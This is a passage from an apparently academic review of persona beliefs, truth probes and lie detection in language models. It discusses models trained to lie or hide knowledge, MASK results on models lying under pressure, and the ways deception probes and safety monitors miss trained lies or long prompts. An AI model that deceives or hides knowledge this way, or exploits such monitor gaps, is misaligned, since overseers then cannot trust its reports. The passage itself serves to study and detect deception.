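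The contexts also differ in how clearly they indicate what the speaker accepts. Slocum and colleagues' prompts contain arguments for the false fact, and the chakra conversation contains the model's own assertions. A party label indicates a view without any argument, because the training text contains a lot about what American parties think about elections. It presumably contains much less about Darwin's opinion of the aether, so a model could play Darwin convincingly without representing any particular view of it.

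The choice of probe may matter most. Sturgeon and colleagues trained theirs on bare sentences, which don't call for a reply. Kozlowski and colleagues trained theirs at the point where the assistant is about to respond, and Slocum and colleagues used questions with proposed answers. Probes trained on examples that call for a reply can learn to track the expected answer, which a prompt can easily change (see the previous section). The opposite-day refit by Lampinen and colleagues only partly corrects for this.

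One experiment could separate these factors. Researchers would have Llama 3.3 70B play Darwin and a political partisan, and would use both settled and contested claims for each. Half of the prompts would only describe the character, and the other half would also state the character's view of the claim. Researchers would then apply two probes, one trained on bare sentences and the other on answers to questions, to the activations at the end of the user's statement and just before the reply.

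If this explanation is right, the probe's readings should shift most when it is trained on answers and applied just before the reply, and when the prompt states the view or the claim is contested. Readings for settled claims should hardly shift when the probe is trained on bare sentences and applied at the end of the statement, unless the prompt argues for those claims. If all the readings shifted equally, the differences between the studies would need another explanation.

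### What survives a prompt and what training can break

A model can keep a character's identity without adopting the character's beliefs. *Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how firmly models kept an identity, partly by telling them to step out of character and say who they really were. A two-sentence system prompt made GPT-4.1 keep Voldemort's identity at least as firmly as fine-tuning did. Llama 3.3 70B was also firm, scoring 0.96 out of 1, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.35. But when models played Marie Curie, whom they could also portray in depth, their answers to questions about harm and morality stayed almost unchanged. Similarly, in Sturgeon and colleagues' work, a model playing Darwin gave up the belief in the aether but continued to speak as Darwin.

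A model's beliefs about settled facts therefore stay roughly the same when a prompt merely describes a character. For example, Llama still mostly marks the aether as false while speaking as a man who believed in it. Its beliefs can shift when a claim is contested or when the context itself asserts the claim. Any shift caused by a prompt ends with the conversation.

Training can also change what the model marks as true in later conversations. The medical model showed this without a persona prompt, so its default behaviour had changed. Sturgeon and colleagues tested character training with the character's system prompt in place, so it is unclear whether the same weights would also mark the aether claim as truer when used as an ordinary assistant. If they didn't, one network would contain two assessments of the same claim, and the prompt would select between them.

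The wrong-answer experiments come closer to showing an actual division. After training, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' model gave false answers when it responded freely but favoured true ones when it chose from a list, with no change of persona. Uncertainty alone wouldn't produce such opposite behaviour on the same kind of question, but a single set of beliefs could if training had taught the model to lie only when it writes its own answers.

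## Whether anything in the model knows more than the persona

The model that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained on wrong answers seems to lie. The character it plays may know the truth and be dishonest, or the character may be sincerely mistaken while some other part of the network holds the truth and supplies the errors. The model's replies could be identical in both cases.

Under the definition adopted earlier, a belief holds across a range of contexts, and the range differs among the main candidates for the believer. If the weights believe something, the model relies on it in every conversation. An instance's belief need only hold within one conversation, and a persona's belief holds wherever that persona is speaking. The remaining candidate is a predictor that simulates the persona and has its own view of the facts, separate from its record of what the persona thinks.

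### The weights, the conversation or the character

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), argues that users talk to a "quasi-agent" with "quasi-beliefs", states that explain some of what beliefs explain, whether or not they are real beliefs. He ties this agent to the conversation. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, report his three reasons for rejecting the model as the agent: it is an abstract function, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves too differently across contexts to have a coherent character. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because different servers may handle successive turns of one conversation while each handles many other conversations.

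That leaves the *virtual instance*, the model as it runs on one conversation, whichever machines do the computing. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares it to an Amazon shopping cart, which is real and lasting even though no single machine contains it. Some services switch models partway through a conversation, so Chalmers settles on the *thread*, which continues through the switch.

The variety of a model's behaviour is a weak reason to deny that its weights have any beliefs. It shows that the weights don't believe everything the model's characters say, but they could still believe that Paris is in France, which the model relies on in almost every role. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) likewise describe the persona as a layer on top of a wider worldview. They gave eight models surveys designed for people. One-sentence prompts such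 as "You are a philosopher" barely changed the models' ratings of how good, safe, enticing and alive the world is, though they changed more answers about subjects such as authority and nature. The short prompts may simply have been irrelevant to the ratings, since being a philosopher doesn't settle whether the world is safe, and a 171-word prompt about mindfulness and care did raise the ratings for "safe" and "alive".

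The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects to every candidate that is supposed to last through a conversation. The network runs once per token, and he argues that only the transcript and the weights link one run to the next, which he considers too little for a continuing mind. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention also links the runs, and carries much more. When Llama 3 70B processes its 101st token, it can draw on the 100 earlier positions through 8 heads in each of 80 layers, giving 64,000 links of 128 numbers each. Some such links carry plans. When Claude had to rhyme with "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" became active before the new line began and guided the line towards that word. A different model taking over halfway might have ended on "habit", so Beckmann and Butlin, unlike Chalmers, think that switching models brings a new mind.

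Their reply shows that successive runs are connected, but the same model can use the transcript to recompute everything that attention carries between them, as servers routinely do. The dispute matters less for factual beliefs. If the network can retrieve a belief about Paris from its weights each time, it doesn't have to carry that belief from one token to the next.

Beckmann and Butlin add two candidates for what holds the beliefs, both based on personas. On the *instance-persona* view, the believer is the part of a conversation in which one persona is active. On the *model-persona* view, the believer is the machinery that produces that persona in any conversation. Both views are meant to give each believer a coherent set of beliefs and desires. If an assistant gradually becomes a character that claims to be conscious and wants autonomy, two such sets predict its behaviour better than one.

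In a small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which Qwen3 32B had drifted into such a character. They left the text alone but shifted the stored activations for the model's earlier replies by about 15% towards the ordinary assistant. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the model always called itself a "ghost in the machine" without the shift and a language model with it. Which character the model speaks as therefore depends partly on its own earlier activations.

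The instance-persona view has a problem because the new character still has access to everything the old one said and planned. Phineas Gage's personality changed radically after an iron rod went through his brain, but he kept his memories, and we normally count him as the same man. The model-persona view has the opposite problem. It treats conversations with the same persona as belonging to one believer, even though they share no memories, so if two users report incompatible news, that believer accepts both reports. Beckmann and Butlin answer that a believer with many branches could hold different beliefs on each, much as a person does at different times. Their view also requires personas to be distinct and recognisable across conversations, and they have only partial evidence for three: the assistant, an "evil" persona and one that claims to be conscious.

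Lampinen and colleagues saw truth readings invert during conversations, which some cite as evidence that a persona has its own view of the facts. The readings inverted on chakras and consciousness but stayed stable on general facts. At most, then, a persona has its own opinions on some subjects and shares the rest of its beliefs with the other personas.

### Role play with nobody behind it

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe the network behind the characters as a simulator. Its characters can appear to have beliefs and goals, but the simulator has none of its own, and it is "role-play all the way down". Suppose developers freeze a model's weights before Argentina wins the 2022 World Cup, and the model later names France as champions. Shanahan and colleagues say that the model doesn't believe this but is playing a knowledgeable person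 from an earlier time, who would believe it.

In this example nothing in the network knows more than the character, since the weights contain no record of Argentina's win. We would make the same predictions whether we attributed the mistake to the simulator or to the character. Their example of a dishonest car dealer is more useful. A model playing the dealer has to lie about a car's age to a buyer who knows only its mileage, and about its mileage to a buyer who knows only its age. The network must use the true age and mileage to choose these lies. But the dealer knows both too, so the network needn't know more than the character.

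Shanahan and colleagues limit their account to base models and accept that fine-tuning may blur the distinction between simulator and character. Chalmers has since argued that Claude doesn't role-play the Assistant but "realizes" it. Jack Lindsey, one of the researchers behind the persona selection model, asked whether a model that writes John F. Kennedy's lines in a transcript also realizes Kennedy. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* replies that the Assistant is a far more accurate self-description than Kennedy. An LLM that models itself as an AI assistant will encounter the users and Python interpreters it predicts, whereas one that models itself as Kennedy can't phone his wife or explain why it knows every common programming language. This is a good reason to expect training to favour the Assistant's beliefs about itself, but it doesn't give the Assistant different facts about chemistry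 from Kennedy's.

### What might exist besides the Assistant

In the *persona selection model* of Marks and colleagues, post-training selects and refines a character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how a chatbot behaves. They argue that post-training is unlikely to build a second agent, because nearly all of it consists of dialogues in which a helpful, knowledgeable person could have written the replies, and adapting an existing ability is easier than learning a new one. They are unsure whether anything else in the network has goals, and describe a range of views. The last column of the table extends their discussion by applying each view to knowledge.

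| View | What exists besides the Assistant | What it could know that the Assistant doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | A simulation engine without goals | Facts in the weights that don't fit the character |
| Router | A simple mechanism that selects the persona | Little, but it can select a persona that lacks a fact |
| Actor | Another human-like persona that plays the Assistant | Whatever the actor leaves out of the performance |
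| Narrative | A story with its own direction, such as a helper's corruption | How the story will go |
| Shoggoth (a monster from horror fiction) | An alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own ends | Potentially anything in the weights |

On the router view, a model could mislead people without any persona lying. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob's denial would be sincere, even though the network's weights contain the Olympic results.

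Marks and colleagues also found that in a post-trained model, the Assistant's preferences can affect text that the Assistant isn't writing. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who is flipping a coin to choose between a harmless problem about dice (heads) and a script for poisoning a city's water (tails). Claude continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 such prompts, its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal chances. This could mean that the network itself has acquired the Assistant's preferences, or only that the Assistant's traits affect everything the network generates. Claude Opus 4.6 showed no sign of a permanent agent when it received "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting. It treated the request as part of a programming file and continued the file.

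### Truth as what reliable authors say

Training text doesn't label which statements are true, so a predictor that knows more than its characters needs another way to learn this. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed an early answer, the *persona hypothesis*, in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. Reliable sources tend to agree with one another and write in similar ways, so a network can group them into a "truthful persona", infer whether such an author is writing a given text, and continue it accordingly.

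"Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models" reports tests on Alpaca, an early chat model. Fine-tuning it on true answers to questions about common misconceptions raised the share of truthful answers to unrelated questions from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers lowered it to 10%. Since a fact about blood types doesn't help anyone answer a question about climate, the paper concludes that training changed what kind of speaker the model was playing. Part of the gain may instead come from the model learning to answer "no", which is often the right answer in that set of questions. On a second set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the share only from 54% to 59%, a difference within the margin of error, while training on false ones lowered it to 31%.

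Joshi and colleagues then trained a four-layer network on arithmetic so that they could control its training data. Every training example named an agent and gave an equation with an invented operator, which had a "true" and a "false" meaning. If the true meaning was addition and the false one subtraction, applying the operator to 3 and 2 gave 5 under the true meaning and 1 under the false one. Truthful agents used the true meaning at least 80% of the time, and untruthful agents used it at most 20% of the time.

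Three agents, A, B and C, used all four operators in the training data. Four others, D to G, used only three, and the researchers tested how the network would complete their equations with the fourth. In one version, A and B were truthful about every operator and C about none. The network then gave true answers for G, who had been truthful about the other three, and false ones for D, who hadn't. In the other version, A, B and C were each truthful about a different pair of operators, so truthfulness was no longer a trait that agents shared. The network now tended to give false answers even for G, because the agent most similar to G used the false meaning of the fourth operator. The training data included the true meaning of every operator in both versions, but the network could treat truthfulness as a general trait only when some agents were truthful about every operator.

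Next, Joshi and colleagues tested whether the network computes only the answer that suits the agent. In the version with consistently truthful agents, they probed the last layer at the equals sign, before any answer appeared.

| Answer the probe predicts | Accuracy for D, untruthful | Accuracy for G, truthful |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | 93% | 100% |
| Control for the true answer | 48% | 46% |
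| False answer | 96% | 79% |
| Control for the false answer | 25% | 24% |

The control probes tested for the result of an unrelated operation. The network had evidently computed both answers regardless of which agent was speaking, then selected the one that matched that agent. In that sense, it contained more information than D's answers revealed.

However, as in Andreas's miniature encyclopedia, the network had no independent basis for treating one answer as true. "True" is the experimenters' name for the meaning that A and B prefer, so the probes show two answers and a way of choosing between them, but not that the network believes either. Joshi and colleagues also made both meanings equally easy to compute and named the agent each time, whereas a language model usually has to infer who is writing.

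### Teaching Qwen that Qwen is wrong

Training a model on a description of a character can change how the model plays that character. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although they had never given it an example of Pangolin doing so. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, a 2026 research note, applies the same idea to false beliefs.

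The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on about 20,000 generated documents, each around 1,000 tokens long, saying that Qwen3 believes something false. One set described Qwen3 as believing that the enzyme complex pyruvate dehydrogenase works without lipoic acid. The documents also said that this is an error, and none showed Qwen3 making it. The researchers then asked the model 16 questions, four times each. Half were about Qwen3's supposed mistake and half about the biochemistry itself. Another model graded how far each answer accepted the false claim.

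They repeated this with four different system prompts and without one. Two of the prompts told the model that it was Qwen, one briefly and one at length. A third told it to role-play Qwen as well as it could, and the fourth told it that it was Claude.

On the *predictor* view, the network predicts what the Qwen character would say, given that character's beliefs. The model would then make the biochemical mistake when addressed as Qwen and answer correctly otherwise. On the *just-persona* view, nothing beyond the character decides what to say, and the character can use everything the network knows. Since Qwen is supposed to be honest and harmless, the model would then answer correctly under all five prompts.

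| Test | Predictor view | Just-persona view | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless error, documents in training | Error when addressed as Qwen | No error | Moderate adoption when addressed as Qwen, most in role-play |
| Harmful error, documents in training | Error when addressed as Qwen | No error | Much less adoption |
| Harmless error, documents only in the prompt | Error when addressed as Qwen | No error | No adoption under any prompt |
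| Facts from after Qwen's stated cutoff | Qwen refuses to answer | Qwen answers | Few refusals |

The harmful errors included the claim that nickel carbonyl, a very poisonous compound, forms only under hot industrial conditions, when it can form at room temperature. The pattern had exceptions. The model hardly adopted a harmless error about haemoglobin. After training on the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from space, it repeated the myth equally often whether addressed as Claude or as Qwen.

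For the cutoff test, the researchers trained the model on news such as Mark Carney's victory in the 2025 Canadian election, and on the statement that Qwen's knowledge ends in October 2024. A faithful simulation of Qwen shouldn't know who won. Yet the model declined to answer only 5% of the time under the short Qwen prompt and 6% under the long one, compared with 17% in role-play, 2% as Claude and 0% with no system prompt. Before it was trained on these facts, it had declined 36% to 56% of the time, so whether the network had learned the answer mattered most. The small difference between Qwen and Claude is also hard to interpret, because the long prompt includes a cutoff of January 2025 and an instruction to admit the limits of Qwen's knowledge.

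The researchers conclude that Qwen3-32B behaves somewhat like a predictor but is mostly well described as just Qwen. They had thought the model might plausibly adopt the false beliefs much more strongly than it did.

### Other explanations for the errors

Even the moderate adoption of harmless errors may not come from a predictor. "You are Qwen3" could act as an instruction to behave like the Qwen in the documents. Companies do train assistants to adopt the personas described in system prompts, and the prompt with an explicit instruction to role-play produced the most errors. The condition without a system prompt also supports this explanation, because the model is presumably still Qwen there and a predictor should have reproduced Qwen's mistakes, but the model didn't. The predictor view fits this result only if the model is unsure of its identity until a prompt states it.

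*Context distillation* could separate these explanations. Researchers would ask the model about itself under the Qwen prompt, train it to give the same answers without the prompt, and then ask about lipoic acid with no system prompt. The model would now identify as Qwen without being instructed to. If the errors still appeared, that would support the predictor view; if not, the system prompt had probably been working as an instruction.

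The difference between harmless and harmful errors is weaker evidence for the just-persona view than it first appears. The harmful claims may be less plausible, although the researchers point out that plausibility mattered little in similar earlier experiments, and that their claims were far less absurd than some that models had accepted. Safety training may also have suppressed dangerous chemical advice directly, whichever character is speaking. And a predictor might predict a careful answer if everything it learned outside the new documents suggests that Qwen is careful about poisons. A fairer test would pair harmful and harmless claims to which the untrained model assigns equal probability.

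The failure in context is also inconclusive. The prompt had room for only about 30 documents, and a user who pastes them in and then asks about them may seem to be testing the model.

Under the Qwen prompt, the model readily explained that Qwen is wrong about lipoic acid, but then made the mistake itself when asked about the enzyme directly. This fits neither view neatly. The character could state the truth, depending on what the question asked about, so this isn't a case of a knowledgeable predictor simulating an ignorant character. The errors appeared within 500 training steps when the model answered without reasoning, but took more than 3,000 to reach the same level when it reasoned first. Perhaps the reasoning brought up the correct fact before the model answered.

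### What a persona's errors imply about storage

If a persona can use everything the network knows, that is evidence that all personas share one store of knowledge. The documents about Carney were ordinary news and weren't written in Qwen's voice. If each persona had its own store, training would have had to add the election result to Qwen's store too, even though other documents placed the event after Qwen's cutoff. It is simpler to suppose that the network recorded the result once and that every persona can retrieve it. The evidence covers only a few prominent events in one model, and it doesn't rule out duplicate records that happen to agree.

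Personas can share one store of facts even if one of them makes its own errors. To learn that Qwen is wrong about lipoic acid, a network needs the correct fact and a second fact about Qwen. One store can hold both, just as a novelist can remember the real date of a battle and the date a character gives. The model may use the second fact to choose its words when it speaks as Qwen. When the same model was addressed as Claude, it gave the correct fact, so the training hadn't overwritten that fact.

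The errors would be evidence against a shared store of knowledge if they affected more than what the character says. Suppose the model, addressed as Qwen, designs an experiment that leaves out lipoic acid. It is then trained on documents that never mention Qwen but say that the enzyme fails without lipoic acid. If the model used this information when addressed as Claude but still left out lipoic acid when addressed as Qwen, the two personas would be relying on different records of the same fact. The Qwen experiments included neither a practical task of this kind nor a later correction.

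## What reading a model's beliefs requires

Suppose a company trains a language model to write complex software, and some of the training examples contain security holes. The model may learn to write insecure code whenever a request resembles those examples, even if it could recognise the holes. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) uses this case to explain why someone might want to read a model's knowledge from its activations. Engineers who can't check all the code could at least find out whether the model represents it as safe.

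Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the general problem in 2021 and called it *eliciting latent knowledge*. The aim is to get a model to report what it knows even when people can't verify the answer and have no reason to trust it. Researchers can test a method only on questions whose answers they know, but they want to use it on questions whose answers they don't know.

One approach is to question the model neutrally and compare its answers with what it says under pressure. Another is to train a probe on labelled examples, either of true and false statements or of honest and deceptive replies. Some researchers have also searched the activations, without labels, for a signal that is logically consistent, as truth should be. All of these approaches depend on the same four premises:

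- The model takes some answer to the question to be true.
- The internal sign of this is the same where researchers fitted their tool and where they use it.
- The sign reports the model's own view, and not the view of the character it is playing or the answer its listener expects.
- The sign bears on what the model does.

When researchers question a model instead of probing it, the "sign" is its neutral answer.

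### Finding out what a model takes to be true

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, collected 1,500 situations that give a model a reason to lie about a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. They record what the model says under pressure and ask it about the fact three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no facts, they add two indirect questions. If the neutral answers agree, they treat that answer as the model's belief and count a contrary statement under pressure as a lie. If the answers conflict, they treat the model as having no belief about the fact, so it can't have lied.

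Among ten well-known models of early 2025, the share of lies ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Larger models gave consistent neutral answers more often, which fits Smolin and Wilder's finding that one degree of belief explains most of what a strong model says about a case. So we can fairly safely assume that there is an answer to find for well-known facts and for cases that the prompt describes in full. This assumption is wrong when a model claims to have picked a secret animal but has never settled on one.

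It can also fail for models that researchers have trained to lie. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. It may instead have come to believe that the sky is green, or have learned to produce the sentence automatically. Cooney and colleagues studied seven families of models that were supposed to lie about hidden knowledge and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to hide.

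One of these families comes from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), which trained a model to write as if it knew that the user was a woman, and to deny knowing this when asked. Cooney and colleagues gave this model new tasks that depend on the user's gender, such as translating "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb ending differs for men and women, and found that it still assumed a man 23% of the time. They then trained their own versions, which assumed the intended gender 60% of the time when built on Qwen 3.5 27B and 78% when built on Qwen 3.6 27B. Even a fully coherent model wouldn't reach 100%, because some tasks have acceptable answers that don't reveal a gender.

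To test a lie detector, researchers need a model that believes the opposite of what it says, but showing that it does is already a form of lie detection. They can therefore test detectors only on lies that some other method can expose.

### Detecting unfamiliar kinds of lies

In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published a deception probe, often called the Apollo probe. They trained it on a model's activations while the model completed factual statements under instructions to be honest or deceptive. They reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive replies while flagging 1% of ordinary ones. When Cooney and colleagues found and corrected a mistake in how the released code sets the threshold, the share of deceptive replies caught fell to 73%.

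Such probes have done worse in other tests. Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues assembled Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that models told because of a prompt or because of their training. According to Cooney and colleagues, both deception probes and a detector based on unrelated follow-up questions performed near chance in many of the benchmark's settings.

Cooney and colleagues compared prompted and trained lies more directly. Besides the Apollo probe, they tested a "did you lie?" probe, which uses the model's activations while it answers that question about its last message. For a third detector, they asked the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after a reply and looked for a pattern in the probabilities of its answers. The table gives the median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared), with the AUROC in brackets.

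| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 (0.91) | 0.52 (0.75) |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 (0.87) | 0.65 (0.75) |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 (0.93) | 0.50 (0.62) |

The Apollo probe still scores trained lies above honest replies three times out of four, but its original threshold no longer separates the two. Some of the signal carries over, although a monitor that uses that threshold gets almost no benefit from it.

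To find out what caused the drop, the researchers gave ordinary models the instructions behind the gender secret as a system prompt. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions already did badly there, so the unfamiliar kind of lie was a problem for them even without fine-tuning. The "did you lie?" probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning had changed the signal it reads. A separate language model that read the reasoning did best on the fine-tuned models' lies, at 0.82, but the comparison favours it because the researchers had kept only lies that show in the reasoning.

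Probes can fail on new kinds of input even when they are trained to detect something other than belief. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which experts can label without knowing what the model believes. A linear probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 14% of these requests in short prompts and 99% in very long ones, because the harmless text around the request lowered the average.

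Training a more flexible probe on long prompts cut its miss rate on long attacks from 88% to 1.3%, but raised the cost of training 22-fold. Kramár and colleagues got most of that benefit by training only on short prompts and scoring each prompt by its highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens. This version missed 3% of long attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts. A version that used the highest-scoring individual tokens missed no long attacks, but flagged 44% of long harmless prompts. Google now uses probes of this general kind in Gemini. If prompt length alone can make a probe miss something as plain as an attack request, a truth probe fitted to single sentences should be tested on long conversations before anyone relies on it there.

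### Searching for consistency without labels

*Contrast-consistent search*, which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, was meant to avoid the need for labels. It takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and forms a pair of texts, x⁺ ending in "Yes" and x⁻ ending in "No". After removing the average difference between texts that end in "Yes" and texts that end in "No", it looks for a probe p that minimises

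loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

over many questions. The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one. The second rules out the trivial solution of giving 0.5 to everything. A probe that gives 0.6 to "Yes" and 0.4 to "No" has a loss of 0.16, while one that gives 0.99 and 0.01 has a loss of 0.0001. The search therefore favours extreme numbers however unsure the model is, and can't recover a degree of belief like the z that Smolin and Wilder estimated.

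Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the loss doesn't single out truth either. A probe can track any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, by giving 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two numbers always add up to one and the smaller is always 0, so the loss is zero. The property that stands out most in the activations determines which of these zero-loss probes the search finds.

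"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" found that truth often wasn't the feature that stood out in a model's activations. The experiments ran film reviews through Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, and looked for a probe that would tell positive reviews from negative ones. When "Banana" or "Shed" was added at random to the end of each prompt, the probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of them identified the added word perfectly. When the prompts instead included a sentence giving the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion rather than the review's.

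Farquhar and colleagues admit that the probe in the second experiment may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice. This explanation fits less well with another of their experiments, in which a character named Alice sorts texts by topic. She dislikes capitalism and always answers wrongly when the topic is a company. The prompt never states her answer to the final question, yet almost half of the probes gave her wrong answer for companies while classifying other topics well.

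Farquhar and colleagues expect the difficulty to outlast this method. A character's beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own, so more consistency tests won't distinguish the two. Burns had suggested that only a few signals in a network would look like truth, and that researchers could list them all and pick out the one that represents the model's own beliefs. They reply that it is useful for a network trained on the internet to represent the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people.

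That is a good reply for contested subjects, but characters agree on most plain facts. A signal for what a conservative believes and a signal for what is true should differ on only a small share of questions, and a few labelled examples of those questions could separate the two signals. But using labels makes the method partly supervised again.

Levinstein and Herrmann also found in 2023 that unsupervised search can settle on features unrelated to truth. Supervised probes need labelled statements, but people can label only the statements they can check, and eliciting latent knowledge is meant for those they can't. Researchers have continued to work on unsupervised search. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) used it on 16 models of up to 9 billion parameters to test whether readings reverse between matched harmful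 and safe statements. A model that steadily favoured the harmful statements would also count as consistent under this test.

### Quirky models

The most encouraging evidence comes from Mallen and colleagues, who trained models to give wrong answers to questions they can also answer correctly. They fine-tuned eight base models on each of 12 tasks, producing 96 "quirky" models. A quirky model answers correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and follows a specific wrong rule when the name is Bob. The Bob rule for addition is to accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high. The rule for a geography task is to place a city in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich.

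The probes were trained only on Alice's prompts, where the correct answer is the same as the answer the model is about to give, so they could have learned to predict either one. On Bob's prompts the two answers differ, and probes in the middle layers still mostly predicted the correct one.

Mallen and colleagues scored the probes by how much of the gap between Bob and Alice they closed:

gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

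The floor is the AUROC that a probe gets on the truth if it has learned Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe on Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. The researchers also imitated the case where people can't check the answers, by training on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and testing on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.79, with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, and so recovered 75% of the gap. This partly answers the worry about labels, because what a probe learned from easy questions was still useful on hard ones.

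Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% when given only Alice's easy questions and 15% when given all the questions, which is the intended use. Its one advantage was that its probes rarely switched to Bob's answers.

These models are easier to read than a real liar might be. Each learned right and wrong answers to the same questions side by side, with a name indicating which to give, so training strongly favored computing both, as the small arithmetic network of Joshi and colleagues did. A probe that detected what Alice would say, rather than what is true, would also pass every test, since Alice is never wrong. Bob's influence depends on a single word. By contrast, the long conversation about chakras reversed the readings of even a refitted probe. A model playing a role therefore sometimes, but not always, keeps a readable truth signal.

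### When the prompt changes the belief

Tests of lie detectors usually assume that a model holds the same beliefs across contexts. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe a case where it may not. They told Google's Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, and then found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. Telling Gemini to "Pretend you are Qwen" didn't have this effect. They conclude that the system prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, "I am Qwen" is sincere, and a test that labels it as a lie is wrong.

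Persistence alone doesn't prove this, because GPT-4.1 kept claiming to be Voldemort just as persistently when researchers asked who it really was. The contrast between the two prompts is better evidence. Still, a model has little evidence about which model it is, and a developer's statement is a reasonable source. A one-line prompt would be less likely to change its belief about where Paris is.

MASK has the reverse problem. In one of its scenarios, the model plays a secret service agent, and the President asks whether some documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote its reply as fiction, describing the agent snapping to attention before he lies. A model that writes a character's lie is not itself lying to the user. When Smith and colleagues told models that they could stop role-playing, the models almost always returned to their real identity. When asked who would write such prompts, Gemini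 often guessed an AI safety researcher.

Ren and colleagues tried to prevent both problems by excluding obvious fiction and prompts that offer "new evidence", which could change the model's belief. When they took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether it had lied, its answers matched their labels 84% of the time. That is evidence that the model still had access to the correct fact, but an actor would also agree afterwards that the lines were false. MASK therefore provides fairly good evidence that a model produces statements it would otherwise reject, but weaker evidence that it is trying to deceive anyone.

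Comparing a model's answer in a neutral context with its answer under another prompt is safest when the claim is a settled fact and the prompt only describes a character. Sturgeon and colleagues saw little change in Llama's truth readings under those conditions. If the claim is contested, or the prompt argues for it, the model may no longer hold the belief it gave in the neutral context during that conversation.

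### Checking the signal against behaviour

Even a signal that reflects the model's own view might have no effect on what the model does. This may be true of the general truth direction that Ying and colleagues found. In the quirky models, the direction between the average activations for true and false statements influenced the output far more than the directions of more accurate probes did. A signal that doesn't affect the output can still be useful as a warning, but it may stop working if further training changes the activations without changing the answers.

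We can also check a reading of a model's beliefs against its behaviour. Smith and colleagues treat a belief as something that helps to predict what a system will do, and point out that a chatbot gives little to predict, because its actions are just more statements. If a person says a safe is empty but keeps guarding it, the guarding reveals that they believe otherwise. Actions such as editing files or buying supplies can reveal a model's beliefs in the same way, as can the French verb ending it uses in the test of the gender secret. Another way to expose hidden knowledge is to write the opening words of the model's reply and let it continue, which was the best method Cywiński and colleagues found.

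### Attempted repairs

Training a probe on many contexts should help if they include speakers who sincerely believe something false, like the believer in chakras. Variety alone doesn't guarantee better accuracy. When Cooney and colleagues trained the Apollo probe on more varied data, its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) instead restrict what a probe can learn. They had Llama 3.2 3B answer questions as eight deceptive characters, including a spin doctor and a cover-up operator, and as seven honest ones, including a whistleblower and a fact-checker. The questions gave the characters chances to leave things out, such as past warnings in a project handover. They averaged the activations over each character's replies to get one vector per character, then used principal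 component analysis to find the directions along which these vectors differ most. The first direction cleanly separated the honest characters from the deceptive ones.

They describe every new reply by its position along the top three directions and train an ordinary linear probe on those three numbers. With only three inputs, the probe can't learn most of the quirks of its training set. Across five sets of deceptive replies, three of them from Liars' Bench, it transferred better than a standard probe between most pairs of sets. The largest gains came where the standard probe had transferred badly. Transfer got worse between some pairs where it had already worked well, and some probes did worse on new examples from the dataset they were trained on. The same method helped with five sets of sycophantic replies, which fall into two groups with poor transfer between them. The test sets have only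 22 to 201 examples, so the smaller gains and losses may be noise.

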